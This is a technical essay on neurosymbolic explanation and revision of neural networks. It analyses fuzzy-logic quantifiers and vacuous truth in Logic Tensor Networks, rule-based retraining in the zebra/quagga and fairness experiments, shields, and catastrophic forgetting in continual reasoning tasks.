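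Suppose a user evaluates the zebra rule on the photograph above and on nine images of other things, such as buses and deckchairs. For those nine, equid(x) is 0, so the "if" part is false and the rule is vacuously true, with a score of 1. The average over all ten images is 0.935. A user who sees only this average would think the network follows the rule, although it fails on the only image to which the rule applies.

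A larger p helps if it is used in the right formula. The table compares the error formula with the plain generalised mean, (average of a_i^p)^(1/p), for these ten images.

| p | Error formula | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 0.955 |
| 5 | 0.591 | 0.979 |
| 20 | 0.422 | 0.995 |
| no limit | 0.352 | 1 |

A footnote in the 2021 fairness paper by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez mistakenly gives the plain mean as the formula for "for all", while the discussion of the results associates larger values of p with the minimum. The plain mean approaches the maximum as p grows, which is why Badreddine and colleagues use it for "there exists". It would approach the minimum only if p went towards minus infinity, and the experiments used p = 5. The mistake may be confined to the printed formula, because the paper takes its framework from LTN, where the error form is standard. But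 it could mislead anyone who programs the method from the paper. With a required minimum of 0.9, the ten images would pass at 0.979 when they should fail at 0.591, and raising p to make a fairness rule stricter would make it more lenient.

The choice also affects how to read the main query in the zebra paper, where Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report a truth value of 0.98 for equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x) over 3,000 ImageNet images without giving p. If 0.98 is an ordinary average, the rule could fail completely on 60 of the images. Under the error formula with p = 2, it could fail completely on only one, and with p = 5 a single complete failure would lower the result to about 0.80. They also do not report how many of the images show a striped member of the horse family. The standard ImageNet collection has 1,000 categories, one of which is zebras, so a random sample of 3,000 images would contain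 about three zebras. The network could get all three wrong and the ordinary average would still be 0.999. If they selected mostly horses and zebras, 0.98 is far more impressive.

Stricter ways of calculating "for all" also have problems. Taking the minimum value lets one mislabelled photograph determine the result. Multiplying all the values gives 0.00004 for a thousand images that each score 0.99, and the Łukasiewicz version gives 0 for the same images.

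A better remedy for vacuous truth is to leave out the images to which the rule does not apply. Badreddine and colleagues call this a guarded quantifier. In their example, three objects have the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for some property, and only the last two meet the rule's condition. An "if ... then" rule counts the first object as 1 because it fails the condition, so the average is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.833. Using the condition as a guard excludes that object, and the average becomes (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75. For the ten images above, a guard that admits only striped horses leaves one photograph. Its zebra value is 0.1, so the guarded query "all of these are zebras" scores 0.1.

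The guard has to be a yes or no, so it needs either human labels or a cut-off on the probe's value. With a cut-off, the probe's mistakes affect the test, because any horse the probe misses is left out. If no image passes the guard, "for all" returns 1 by convention, so the rule is again vacuously true. The simplest protection is to report the number of images that pass the guard next to every truth value.

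### Ravens and slopes

Vacuous truth is closely related to an old puzzle in the philosophy of science. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe seems to count as evidence about ravens. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, show that the same problem arises when logical rules are used to score a network. The rule gets the same truth value for a network shown a thousand black ravens and one raven that is not black as for a network shown a thousand things that are neither black nor ravens and one raven that is not black.

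This is a matter of interpretation for a query, but a practical problem when the truth value is used as a training signal. Gradient descent then follows the slopes of the formulas. In the zebra example, the rule's slope is +0.72 for zebra(x), −0.72 for equid(x) and −0.81 for stripe(x), so the strongest push is to lower stripe(x). A step of 0.1 times each slope raises the rule's truth value from 0.352 to 0.507, partly by making the network less certain that a striped animal has stripes. The user presumably wanted only the zebra output to change. Van Krieken and colleagues give a similar case in which a network starts with 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" and could end at 0.3 and 1. The fairly high value for "raven" is the reason for raising "black", but "raven" ends with a low value.

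Many other operators are worse, because they often have no slope at all:

- The minimum has a slope for only one image at a time, which wastes the work done on all the others and concentrates training on the likeliest genuine exception.
- The Łukasiewicz "for all" has a slope for only 1/n! of the possible combinations of n truth values. For ten images that is about one in 3.6 million.
- The Gödel implication, which is 1 if a ≤ c and otherwise c, never lowers the "if" part, even if that is where the mistake lies.

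The error formula for "for all" works better because, with p above 1, its slope is largest for the images with the lowest truth values. Those images therefore affect training most, while the rest still contribute. The slope can become extremely large when every value is close to 1, which Badreddine and colleagues prevent by shifting the inputs very slightly away from the extremes.

van Krieken and colleagues tested the operators on handwritten digits. The network had labels for only 1% of the images and learned from the others through rules such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit". Without rules it recognised 95.2% of the test digits. Product operators with the Reichenbach implication raised this to 96.5%, while the Łukasiewicz operators gave 94.9% and one version of another family, the Yager operators, gave 77.7%. The comparison favours the product operators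 somewhat, since their rules counted ten times as much in the loss.

With the product operators, only 8% of the training signal in this experiment raised the "then" part of a rule, and 72% of that was in the right direction. The other 92% lowered the "if" part, which is like teaching the network that something is not a raven. 99% of that was in the right direction, but chance would do about as well, because very few pairs of digits are, for example, both zeros.

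van Krieken and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which bends the Reichenbach implication into an S-shape so that it has little slope where the rule already holds. According to van Krieken's thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), this version did better in experiments than the other implications. The thesis also mentions a later loss function by other researchers that is meant to reduce the same bias.

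### Queries and saliency maps

A saliency map covers only one image, so to draw a conclusion about zebras in general, a person has to look through many maps and judge what the bright areas have in common. A query replaces this judgment with a calculation, and the user can compare the resulting number with a required minimum or recalculate it after the network has changed. The user can also leave out "for all" to get a separate truth value for each image, then sort the images from lowest to highest value to see the exceptions first.

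Logical queries can also test combinations of features. A map can highlight both the stripes and the outline of a horse, but it cannot show whether the network requires both or whether either is enough. The queries equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x) and stripe(x) → zebra(x) distinguish the two cases, provided the images include striped things that are not horses. Negation can express exceptions, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used it to state that a striped horse that is not black and white, such as the extinct quagga, is not a zebra.

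Some of the advantage comes from the concepts rather than the logic. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps from the caption experiment and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People identified the more important one correctly only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV gave the correct answer for the same networks without any logical rules. The comparison slightly favors TCAV, since nobody in the study had to interpret a TCAV score and the researchers had already chosen the two concepts for TCAV to compare.

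The main drawback of a query is that the user must name the concepts. This requires a vocabulary, example images for every word in it, and access to the network's internal activity, which LIME and SHAP do not require. A query takes little computation. Four probes with 300 images each and a query over 3,000 images take about 4,200 runs of the network, compared with roughly 50,000 for one SHAP explanation in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues. Finding the images takes more work. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept in one case, but Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that collecting examples may sometimes be impractical. They suggest using models that connect images with language, so that a description could replace the examples. Lee and colleagues describe a method of this kind, CLIP-Dissect, which matches parts of a network to the 20,000 most common English words.

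The hardest part is asking the right question, because a query cannot reveal a cue that nobody has defined as a predicate, such as the snow behind the wolves. Lee and colleagues describe a partial solution by Ghorbani and colleagues, which cuts photographs of a class into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts. A person still has to look at each group and decide what it is. Once someone has noticed a cue like the snow, perhaps in a saliency map, a query is a good way to find out how general the problem is.

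Knowing which concept a network relies on is also not enough to correct it. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. A type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 also had a high TCAV score for grade 1. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysm less importance for grade 1, but TCAV offers no way to do that.

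## Retraining the network on a corrected rule

The doctor in the eye-disease study wanted to reduce a concept's influence on the network. A rule in Real Logic could do this, because gradient descent can train the network to raise the rule's truth value the same way it lowers any other loss.

### The revision algorithm

In their fairness paper, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez set out the procedure as a short algorithm. It starts from a dataset and a knowledge base, which is a list of rules that the network should obey. The labels in the dataset also become rules. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, they are

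∀x among those who defaulted: default(x)

∀x among those who repaid: ¬default(x)

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Assign each predicate a network, or one output of a network.
2. Train for a set number of epochs (passes through the data) to raise the combined truth value of all the rules.
3. Calculate the truth value of each query the user has written, and put every query that falls below a chosen minimum on a list of new rules.
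4. Run an explanation method, here SHAP, and look for unwanted behaviour. If there is any, write a rule against it and add that to the list.
5. Merge the list into the knowledge base and resume training from the saved weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for as long as the user wants.

Training minimises

loss = 1 − satisfaction of the knowledge base

where the satisfaction combines the truth values of all the rules, usually with the same kind of formula as "for all". Suppose the two label rules each have a truth value of 0.90 and a new rule has 0.09. With the error formula and p = 2, the satisfaction is 0.47 and the loss is 0.53. A small improvement in the new rule lowers the loss about nine times as much as the same improvement in either label rule, so training concentrates on the new rule. If it rises to 0.94 while both label rules slip to 0.85, the loss falls to 0.13. By the only measure in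 the algorithm the network is now much better, although it fits the labels less well. No step checks its accuracy.

Step 3 assumes that users want the network to follow every rule they query. But a user might enter stripe(x) → zebra(x) only to check whether the network classifies all striped things as zebras. If the network recognises striped deckchairs correctly, the query can get a low value, and the algorithm as printed would add the rule to the knowledge base and train the network to classify deckchairs as zebras. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez avoid this problem in their zebra paper by having the user confirm or reject each revision. The algorithm also only adds rules. If a new rule contradicts an old one, both stay in the loss and training produces a compromise between them, unless the user notices and deletes one.

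### The zebra and the quagga

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez demonstrated a revision on GoogLeNet, using their probes for stripes and the horse family. Some of the settings appear only in Wagner's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (2022). Wagner accepted a probe only if its accuracy was above 0.85, and used p = 2 for the quantifier "for all". This supports the stricter reading of the 0.98 that the rule equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x) scored over 3,000 images.

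The test case was the quagga, whose stripes were brown. GoogLeNet classified a picture of one as a zebra, as the rule would suggest. Biologists count the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, so the network had not really made a mistake. The experiment supposes a user who wants a narrower definition. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez fitted two more probes, one for black-and-white things, bw(x), and one for colourful things, and treated the two as mutually exclusive. They then added the rule

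∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x)

Five iterations of retraining raised the rule's truth value from 0.09 to 0.94. The network then no longer classified the quagga as a zebra (the zebra output was 0.08), but the probes still detected a striped member of the horse family in the same picture (equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) scored 0.97).

The starting value of 0.09 is surprisingly low. For a single image, the product formulas reduce the rule's truth value to

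1 − equid × stripe × (1 − bw) × zebra

A bus scores about 1, and so does an ordinary zebra if the probe rates it as black and white. The rule's score should therefore start close to 1 on almost any general collection of photographs. With p = 2, the error formula gives 0.09 only if at least 83% of the images break the rule. If these were the same 3,000 images as before, about 2,500 would have to show striped, horse-like animals that the probe rated as colourful and the network classified as zebras.

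Wagner and d'Avila Garcez may instead have evaluated the rule on a few chosen pictures, perhaps only of quaggas. The rise to 0.94 would then mean that the network had learned the new answer for those pictures. Worse, the colour probe may have rated ordinary zebras as colourful. This could easily happen, because the probe responds to the whole picture and zebras often stand on green grass. The retraining would then have taught the network that many real zebras are not zebras.

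The new rule also has a trivial solution, since a network that never outputs "zebra" satisfies it. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez don't report how often the retrained network still recognised ordinary zebras, or its accuracy on the other 999 ImageNet classes, so readers can't rule this out. The experiment is good evidence that a rule can change the classification of a quagga very quickly, but it doesn't show that the network's other classifications were unaffected.

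The 0.97 is partly reassuring because gradient descent could have satisfied the rule by making the network's internal activity look less striped or less horse-like, and for this picture it evidently did not. How reassuring it is depends on which weights the retraining changed, which Wagner and d'Avila Garcez do not specify. The probes read the activity that GoogLeNet passes to its final classifier. If the retraining changed only the classifier's weights, that activity could not change, so the probes would give the same values as before.

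For one revision in the thesis, all the correct answers are known. Wagner gave a network 22 direct relations among 24 classes, such as that dogs are a subclass of mammals, and general rules from which the indirect relations follow. After a revision without negative examples, the network found every true relation, but only 44% of the relations it asserted were true. When Wagner added negative examples, which were pairs of classes that do not stand in the relation, everything the network asserted was true, but it found only 93% of the true relations. The zebra experiment might also have needed negative examples, in its case ordinary zebras that must remain zebras. A short program in Prolog, a logic programming language, finds all the relations without training, so the experiment is useful mainly as a test of the cycle.

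In the thesis, Wagner rebuilt the wolf-and-husky classifier from 80 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Wagner fitted a snow probe on 25 pictures, ran queries over 1,000 ImageNet images, and confirmed that the "wolf" output was associated with snow, but did not retrain the classifier. Retraining it with a rule against using snow, then trying it on wolves without snow and huskies in snow, would have been a more demanding test of whether the cycle can repair a fault that LIME can reveal but not correct.

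### Fairness rules for simulated borrowers

For their first fairness experiment, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez borrowed an example from SHAP's developers. They simulated 5,000 women and 5,000 men, each with four hidden traits between 0 and 1: income stability, income amount, spending restraint and consistency. The product of the four is the person's "customer quality", which determines the label. The network receives only four observable features: job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. These features contain reporting errors that differ between women and men, but customer quality does not depend on gender in the simulation, so any difference in how the network treats the two groups is a fault.

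They first trained the network for 1,000 epochs on the labels alone, and a SHAP chart then showed a difference between women and men. Next they divided the women into five equal bands by customer quality, did the same for the men, and added a rule for each band:

∀x in the women's band, ∀y in the men's band: default(x) ↔ default(y)

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". After retraining, they report, the disparate impact had fallen from 0.64 to less than 0.001.

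The paper defines disparate impact as the share of the unprivileged group that gets a positive output divided by the share of the privileged group that does. The ideal is 1, and a common industry rule requires at least 0.8. By that definition, the reported figure of less than 0.001 would mean that the unprivileged group almost never got a positive output compared with the privileged group. The figure is most likely a difference, for which the ideal is 0, because the chart's caption describes it as extracted with SHAP and the method in the text compares SHAP values between the groups. The experiment probably did succeed on that measure, but the figure cannot be compared with the disparate impact ratios in the second experiment.

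A person's SHAP values add up to the difference between that person's output and the average output, so the measure, the women's mean total minus the men's, equals the difference between the two groups' average outputs. That difference can be calculated without SHAP, but SHAP also breaks it down by feature, which can single out the contribution of reported income.

The repair does not use this breakdown. None of the five rules mentions reported income, and they would have been the same if SHAP had pointed to late payments. Step 4 of the algorithm leaves the user to turn a finding into a rule, so SHAP shows the user that the network needs correcting, and the rules supply the correction.

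The rules require more than equal treatment of the two groups. Suppose the network predicts default for 30% of the women and 30% of the men in a band, with outputs of exactly 0 or 1. Default rates are equal, but only 58% of all woman-man pairs match (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If the network instead predicts default for 30% of the men and none of the women, 70% of the pairs match. So with an ordinary average, the biased network scores higher on the rule. The score reaches 1 only if everyone in the band gets the same prediction. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) write that with averaging, both groups should default equally often on average, but the pairwise rule does not measure that. This matters little in the simulation, because customer quality determines the label and most bands are nearly uniform, but real borrowers in the same band differ much more.

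The paper does not give the network's accuracy after this revision. It acknowledges that the experiment assumes an objective measure of who is similar to whom, which a lender seldom has.

### Adult, German and COMPAS

The second experiment uses three standard datasets: Adult, for predicting income, with 45,222 people; German, for credit risk, with 1,000; and COMPAS, for predicting reoffending, with 6,172. The protected attribute is gender in the first two and race in COMPAS. The datasets have no measure of true customer quality, so Wagner and d'Avila Garcez built the bands from the network's scores. They trained the network without fairness rules, ran it on the whole training set, sorted each group by score and divided each into fifths. The highest-scoring fifth of the women, for example, then had to get the same predictions as the highest-scoring fifth of the men.

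This method can correct a network that scores all women too low, because it compares a woman's rank among women with a man's rank among men. But it cannot correct the ranking within each group, so if the network orders women by the wrong feature, the bands keep that order and retraining may well reinforce it. The method also assumes that the two groups should have the same spread of outcomes. This is the aim of demographic parity, a fairness measure that requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute, but the paper justifies the rules by a different aim, treating similar people alike.

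Before the fairness rules were added, disparate impact was 0.4 or lower on all three datasets, the demographic parity gap, which should be 0, was at least 0.03, and the rules' satisfaction level was below 0.5. The program probably used the error formula for "for all", not the plain mean that the paper prints. With yes-or-no outputs and p = 5, the plain mean would fall below 0.5 only if about 97% of the pairs disagreed, whereas the error formula does so with far less disagreement. But a low value under the error formula is weak evidence of bias, because the network that predicts default for 30% of both groups would score only 0.16.

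After retraining, the networks met the thresholds for both fairness measures. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez compare them with FNNC, a neural network by Padala and Gujar that also adds fairness penalties to its loss and adjusts their weight during training. They report that their own networks' accuracy was 7.1% higher on average across the three datasets, with less variation between runs. Their network was nevertheless smaller, with layers of 100 and 50 units, compared with up to 500 per layer in FNNC.

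The gain is less informative than it sounds. Wagner took FNNC's results from its developers' paper and did not rerun the system, so differences in data preparation or training could account for some of it. The thesis also gives two different network sizes and two different limits on training time for these experiments. The comparison omits the most useful baseline, the same network without the fairness rules. A fairness rule usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and that baseline would show by how much. Still, the results make it credible that rules in the loss can compete with a method built specifically for fairness.

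The network needs a person's gender or race only during training, so a lender would not have to ask applicants for it. There is also a limit to how strict the rules can be, because values of p above 5 sometimes produced invalid numbers in the gradients when Wagner trained on low-precision graphics hardware.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez already knew that these datasets lead to unfair models, so they went straight to the fairness measures instead of first using SHAP to detect bias. The evidence that SHAP and logical rules work well together therefore comes only from the simulated borrowers.

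### The journal's reviewers

When Wagner and d'Avila Garcez presented both lines of work in a journal as an approach to AI alignment, the three reviewers objected mainly to the argument. *NAI Review Revision* (Wagner, 2024) lists their comments and the replies. One reviewer asked what fairness and explanation have in common, and whether they are all that matters for aligning AI with human values. Another found the manuscript vague and its novelty unclear. The third raised the problem of reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rules while using the wrong concepts.

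Wagner and d'Avila Garcez responded to the comments only by rewriting. They wrote a new introduction and now concede that fairness and explanation are not sufficient for alignment, leaving privacy, avoidance of harm and autonomy to future work. They also added a paragraph on reasoning shortcuts, saying they expect human involvement to reduce the risk, but they did not test this. The published article repeats the numbers from 2021. In the comments Wagner lists, nobody asked how well GoogLeNet recognised ordinary zebras after the revision, though this would have been simple to measure.

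The first reviewer also asked whether systems other than Logic Tensor Networks could be used instead. The article now mentions alternatives, but most of them also put the rules into the loss function.

### When rules crowd out the labels

Rules added to the loss compete with the labels and can make the network fit the labels much worse. De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, measured this on records of real processes, including the hospital treatment of sepsis patients. A network predicted one of two outcomes from the events so far. The added rules came from experts or from automatic analysis of the records, and covered things like the order of treatments or the waiting time between them. The table gives the sepsis results for one type of network. F1, given here out of 100, combines the share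 of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the network finds.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, labels only | 88.7% | 70.6 |
| LTN, labels only | 82.6% | 69.1 |
| LTN, labels and rules | 21.4% | 18.8 |
| Two-stage LTN, labels and rules | 89.4% | 75.8 |

With two possible outcomes, an accuracy of 21% is far worse than chance. According to De Santis and colleagues, the network scored this low because it found ways to satisfy the rules vacuously, which lowers the loss, and stopped learning to predict.

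Their remedy has two stages. For five epochs, the loss gives the labels four times the weight of the rules:

loss = 1 − (0.8 × satisfaction of labels + 0.2 × satisfaction of rules)

Each rule then gets a score on separate validation data,

score = average truth value × e^(−λ × variance)

where λ is 1 or 2. A rule with a truth value of 0.9 on every case scores 0.9. A rule that is fully true for half the cases and fully false for the rest has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so with λ = 2 it scores 0.30. The program discards rules below a cut-off and trains for another 50 epochs with those that remain.

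The gain over an ordinary network of the same type was moderate on the other three datasets, where F1 rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points. F1 rose much more, from 73.3 to 90.0, on a sepsis test set with many more cases that complied with the rules. Only 4% of the training cases complied, so the rules supplied information that the data mostly lacked, but a test set chosen for compliance also favours a network trained to comply. De Santis and colleagues introduced the weights and the pruning together, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

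The weights look more useful for revision than the pruning. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's algorithm adds a rule because the network breaks it, whereas pruning removes a rule if the network still breaks it after five epochs. The quagga rule would probably survive, since it reached 0.94 in five iterations. But if a bias runs throughout the training labels, a rule against it could keep a low score because the labels contradict it, and the program would then discard the correction the user most wanted. A rule that never applies also gets the maximum score.

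### Keeping the rule outside the network

Even with better weights, a rule in the loss affects the network only through training, which turns it into small changes in many of the network's weights. The network then runs without the rule. This makes the rule only a preference, which training can trade off against other goals, as Marra and colleagues note. Even if the rule has a truth value of 0.94 on the images tested, the network can still classify the next quagga as a zebra.

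The alternative is to keep the rule as a separate component that runs whenever the model makes a prediction. Marra and colleagues describe one form, a shield, which checks each proposed output or action and can block or repair it. A shield for the quagga rule would run the three probes on every picture. If they detected a striped, horse-like animal that was not black and white, the shield would reject "zebra" and output the next most likely class. It would apply the rule correctly to every new picture on which the probes are right, without any retraining. The user can withdraw the rule by deleting it, whereas removing a rule from a retrained network requires restoring the old weights or training again.

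In another design, the network outputs only the concepts, and explicit rules derive the answer from them. Suppose such a system defines a zebra as a striped, black-and-white member of the horse family. If the network gives a quagga 0.97 for being a striped member of the horse family and 0.05 for being black and white, the system calculates a zebra score of 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, which shows that colour was the reason for the low score. The retrained GoogLeNet outputs 0.08 without a record of this kind. A user can query the network again, but a high truth value for the colour rule does not prove that colour produced this particular output. Marra and colleagues add that people can correct a mistaken concept in the rule-based system's record, and the developers can then use the correction for further training.

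Explicit rules have their own weaknesses. A shield depends on accurate probes, and if the colour probe rates zebras on green grass as colourful, the shield will reject those zebras every time. A system that decides only by the three named concepts would also accept a white horse in a black-striped blanket as a zebra, while an ordinary network might recognise the horse from details nobody has named. A shield with three probes needs little computation, but Marra and colleagues warn that exact reasoning with probabilities can become intractable for large sets of rules. They suggest settling for bounds on the probability of a violation, or for guarantees that cover only part of a system or only stated operating conditions.

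The choice also depends on the kind of rule. The quagga rule concerns one picture at a time, so a shield can enforce it. The fairness rules compare pairs of people, so no single decision can break them. A lender enforcing them at prediction time would have to compare each applicant with others and know everyone's gender. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use gender only in training, so they don't need it at prediction time. For such rules, training a preference into the weights may be more practical, even though it guarantees nothing about the next applicant.

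## Keeping earlier knowledge through repeated revisions

A new round of training can erase a preference that an earlier round put into the weights. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, matters a good deal when people are meant to repeat the revision cycle as often as they need. As *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) recounts, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) first demonstrated it by training simple networks on one set of data and then on another. Even a little training on the second set made the networks forget much of the first. Continual learning, the field that studies the problem, has produced several remedies but no general solution, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists learning without forgetting among the field's major unresolved challenges.

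### Replaying examples and protecting weights

Two weights are enough to show how forgetting happens. Suppose a model computes

zebra = w₁ × equid + w₂ × stripe

with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so a zebra gets the correct output of 1. A developer now trains it on plain horses, for which the output should be 0. The stripe input is 0 for a horse, so w₂ has no slope and stays at 0.2, while gradient descent lowers w₁ to 0. The model is now right about horses, but a zebra gets only 0.2. Weights of 0 and 1 would be right for both animals, but nothing in the horse examples pushes w₂ upwards.

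One remedy is replay, also called rehearsal, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. If the developer trains on zebras and horses together, the loss reaches zero only at weights of 0 and 1, and gradient descent converges to them. But the developer has to keep some of the old data, which privacy rules or storage limits may prevent.

The other main remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old examples. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method of this kind, uses

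loss = loss on new data + λ × Σ importance × (new weight − old weight)²

where the sum covers all weights, and a weight's importance reflects how strongly the old outputs depend on it. In the example both weights matter equally for zebras. With an importance of 1 for each and λ = 1, training on horses ends at weights of 0.4 and 0.2. A horse then gets 0.4 and a zebra 0.6, so the model is equally wrong about both. The penalty holds each weight in place separately and cannot take into account that a rise in w₂ would make up for a fall in w₁. Large networks usually have many weights that the old examples hardly use, which leaves more room for new learning. But *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that in one theoretical setting, the kernel regime, regularised training does not reduce forgetting at all, because it only amounts to a different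 step size. It also identifies conditions under which ordinary gradient descent forgets very little.

Both remedies involve a trade-off that *LTLZinc* (Lorello, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) describes as one between stability and plasticity. The better a network preserves old knowledge, the harder it is for it to learn anything new. Revision makes this trade-off harder to manage, because the user wants the network to forget one thing and keep the rest. If the replayed examples include a quagga with the old label "zebra", replay works against the correction. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) addresses a similar problem, in which classes the network has already learned change over time, so the network has to retain some knowledge and adapt the rest.

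### The penguin task

A neural-symbolic system can replay rules instead of labelled examples. In *Continual Reasoning*, Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez (2023) train a Logic Tensor Network in stages. Each stage introduces a few new rules and adds a random selection of earlier ones to the loss. Replaying rules doesn't require labels, but it still requires inputs, because a rule about animals has to be evaluated on examples of animals.

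They tested this on a standard puzzle about exceptions. Birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. In classical logic, these statements contradict each other as soon as a penguin exists, and a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion. In non-monotonic logics, it can. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* gives a version in which someone hears that Tweety is a bird and infers that Tweety flies. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw that inference but still believe that Tweety is a bird and that most birds fly. A good revision of the network should also keep both of these beliefs.

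The task has three groups of animals (normal birds, penguins and cows) and eight rules. The most successful curriculum, task separation, orders them as follows:

1. Normal birds and penguins are birds, cows are not, and only the penguins are penguins.
2. Birds fly, and non-birds do not.
3. Penguins do not fly.

The table gives the average satisfaction level of three queries after each stage, in per cent.

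| After | Penguins are birds | Normal birds fly | Penguins do not fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 99.8 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| Stage 2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.01 |
| Stage 3 | 99.5 | 84.7 | 99.7 |

After the first stage, the network has not been trained on flying, so its values for flying are close to 50% for both penguins and normal birds. In the second stage, it learns that birds fly and applies this to penguins, although no rule mentions penguins flying. At the start of the third stage, the value falls sharply for both groups because the network does not yet distinguish between them on this point. Replaying the earlier rules then raises the value for normal birds again, while the value for penguins keeps falling towards zero.

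The recovery is incomplete. "Normal birds fly" ends at 84.7%, about 15 points lower than before the revision, which is a substantial side effect in such a small task. The other curricula did better on this query but worse on the penguins:

| Curriculum | Normal birds are birds | Penguins are birds | Normal birds fly | Penguins do not fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage (baseline) | 97.1 | 61.8 | 96.2 | 62.8 |
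| Random order | 97.7 | 67.1 | 90.5 | 79.7 |
| Knowledge completion | 99.9 | 99.1 | 91.9 | 78.7 |
| Task separation | 99.9 | 99.5 | 84.7 | 99.7 |

The baseline's 61.8% and 62.8% are almost exactly what a compromise between contradictory rules would produce. Suppose a penguin counts as a bird to degree b and as flightless to degree n. Under the product formulas, the rule that birds fly then has a truth value of 1 − bn for that penguin. The three conflicting rules are equally true when b = n = 1 − b², which gives b ≈ 0.618. The network therefore satisfies all three rules about equally and gives no clear answer about penguins.

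The third stage of task separation contains the same contradiction, but there the network learns the exception, and the rule that birds fly ends with a truth value of about 0.01 for penguins. This is most likely because the new rule is in the loss at every step, while the program replays only a random selection of the old ones. If it replayed all of them every time, the loss would be the same as the baseline's, and the even compromise would probably return. So there has to be enough replay to preserve what the network learned about normal birds, but not so much that it can't learn the exception. Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez do not report how the result changes with the amount of replay.

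Knowledge completion teaches facts before general rules. Here it differs from task separation only in moving "penguins are birds" from the first stage to the second. One run failed because the network classified penguins as normal birds and so still predicted that they could fly. The reported average of 78.7% and standard deviation of 43.5% fit five runs, with four at about 98% and one at about 1%. The network in the failed run may have recognised no penguins, which would be another case of vacuous truth. With only one failure, it is hard to tell whether the order of the rules or chance caused it.

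The random curricula varied widely from run to run. In one that worked well, the rule about flightless penguins happened to come last. The revision cycle always puts corrections last, which works well as long as the newest rule should always override earlier ones.

A simpler solution to the puzzle is to write the exception into the rule, so that it reads "birds that are not penguins fly." Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez reject this because the user would have to list every exception, including ostriches. Their objection is fair if the goal is a complete theory of birds, but a user who has just discovered an exception can easily add it to the rule. A single-stage network trained on the amended rule would have been a useful comparison, since it would show whether the stages help with anything except contradictions.

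### Smokers and moving people

Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez also used a standard task about a small group of people, some of whom are friends, smoke or have cancer. Its rules include that friendship is mutual, that friends of smokers smoke and that smokers have cancer. These are tendencies rather than strict laws, so a system has to balance them against one another.

| Query | Single stage | Task separation | Knowledge completion |
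|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers have cancer | 0.715 | 0.806 | 0.978 |
| Friendship is mutual | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.954 |
| Friends of smokers smoke | 0.716 | 0.615 | 0.497 |
| Known smokers smoke | 0.825 | 0.731 | 0.653 |
| All rules together | 0.813 | 0.780 | 0.732 |

The paper emphasises that knowledge completion gave the highest value for five of the nine rules, compared with three for the baseline. But the satisfaction of the whole knowledge base, which LTN training is meant to raise, was highest when training was not divided into stages. Under knowledge completion, the value for the rule that friends of smokers smoke fell from 0.742 after the second stage to 0.497 after the third, in which the network learned the rules about cancer.

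The decline for the known smokers is more worrying, because they are facts from the data. Their value fell from 0.999 after the first stage to 0.811 after the second and 0.653 after the third, despite replay. As in the raven example, gradient descent can satisfy "smokers have cancer" by lowering the "if" part, so the rise to 0.978 may have come partly from lowering the value of these facts. A user who checked only the newly trained rule would think the revision had worked very well.

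The third experiment used the first task of bAbI, a collection of short stories with questions. For example, a story in which Mary went to the office and Jack travelled to the garden might be followed by the question "Where is Mary?" GPT-3 translated the sentences into logical rules, and the network learned them in story order. It answered 96.9% of the test questions correctly, just above the task's 95% threshold for success. The experiment did not include a single-stage comparison.

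This differs somewhat from correcting a mistake. If Mary leaves the office, the earlier belief was true when the network learned it, but the world has since changed. *Updates in Answer Set Programming* explains that logicians call this an update and distinguish it from a revision, which brings in new information about a world that has stayed the same. Good results on the bAbI stories are therefore only indirect evidence that a network can correct its errors.

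### Replaying concepts

In the penguin task, the network could satisfy a rule by changing what counted as a penguin. COOL (concept-level continual learning) is a method designed to keep such concepts stable. Marconato and colleagues introduced it in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) for systems in which a network recognises concepts, and rules fixed for each task then derive the answer from them. The method assumes that different tasks often share concepts whose meaning stays the same even when the rules change.

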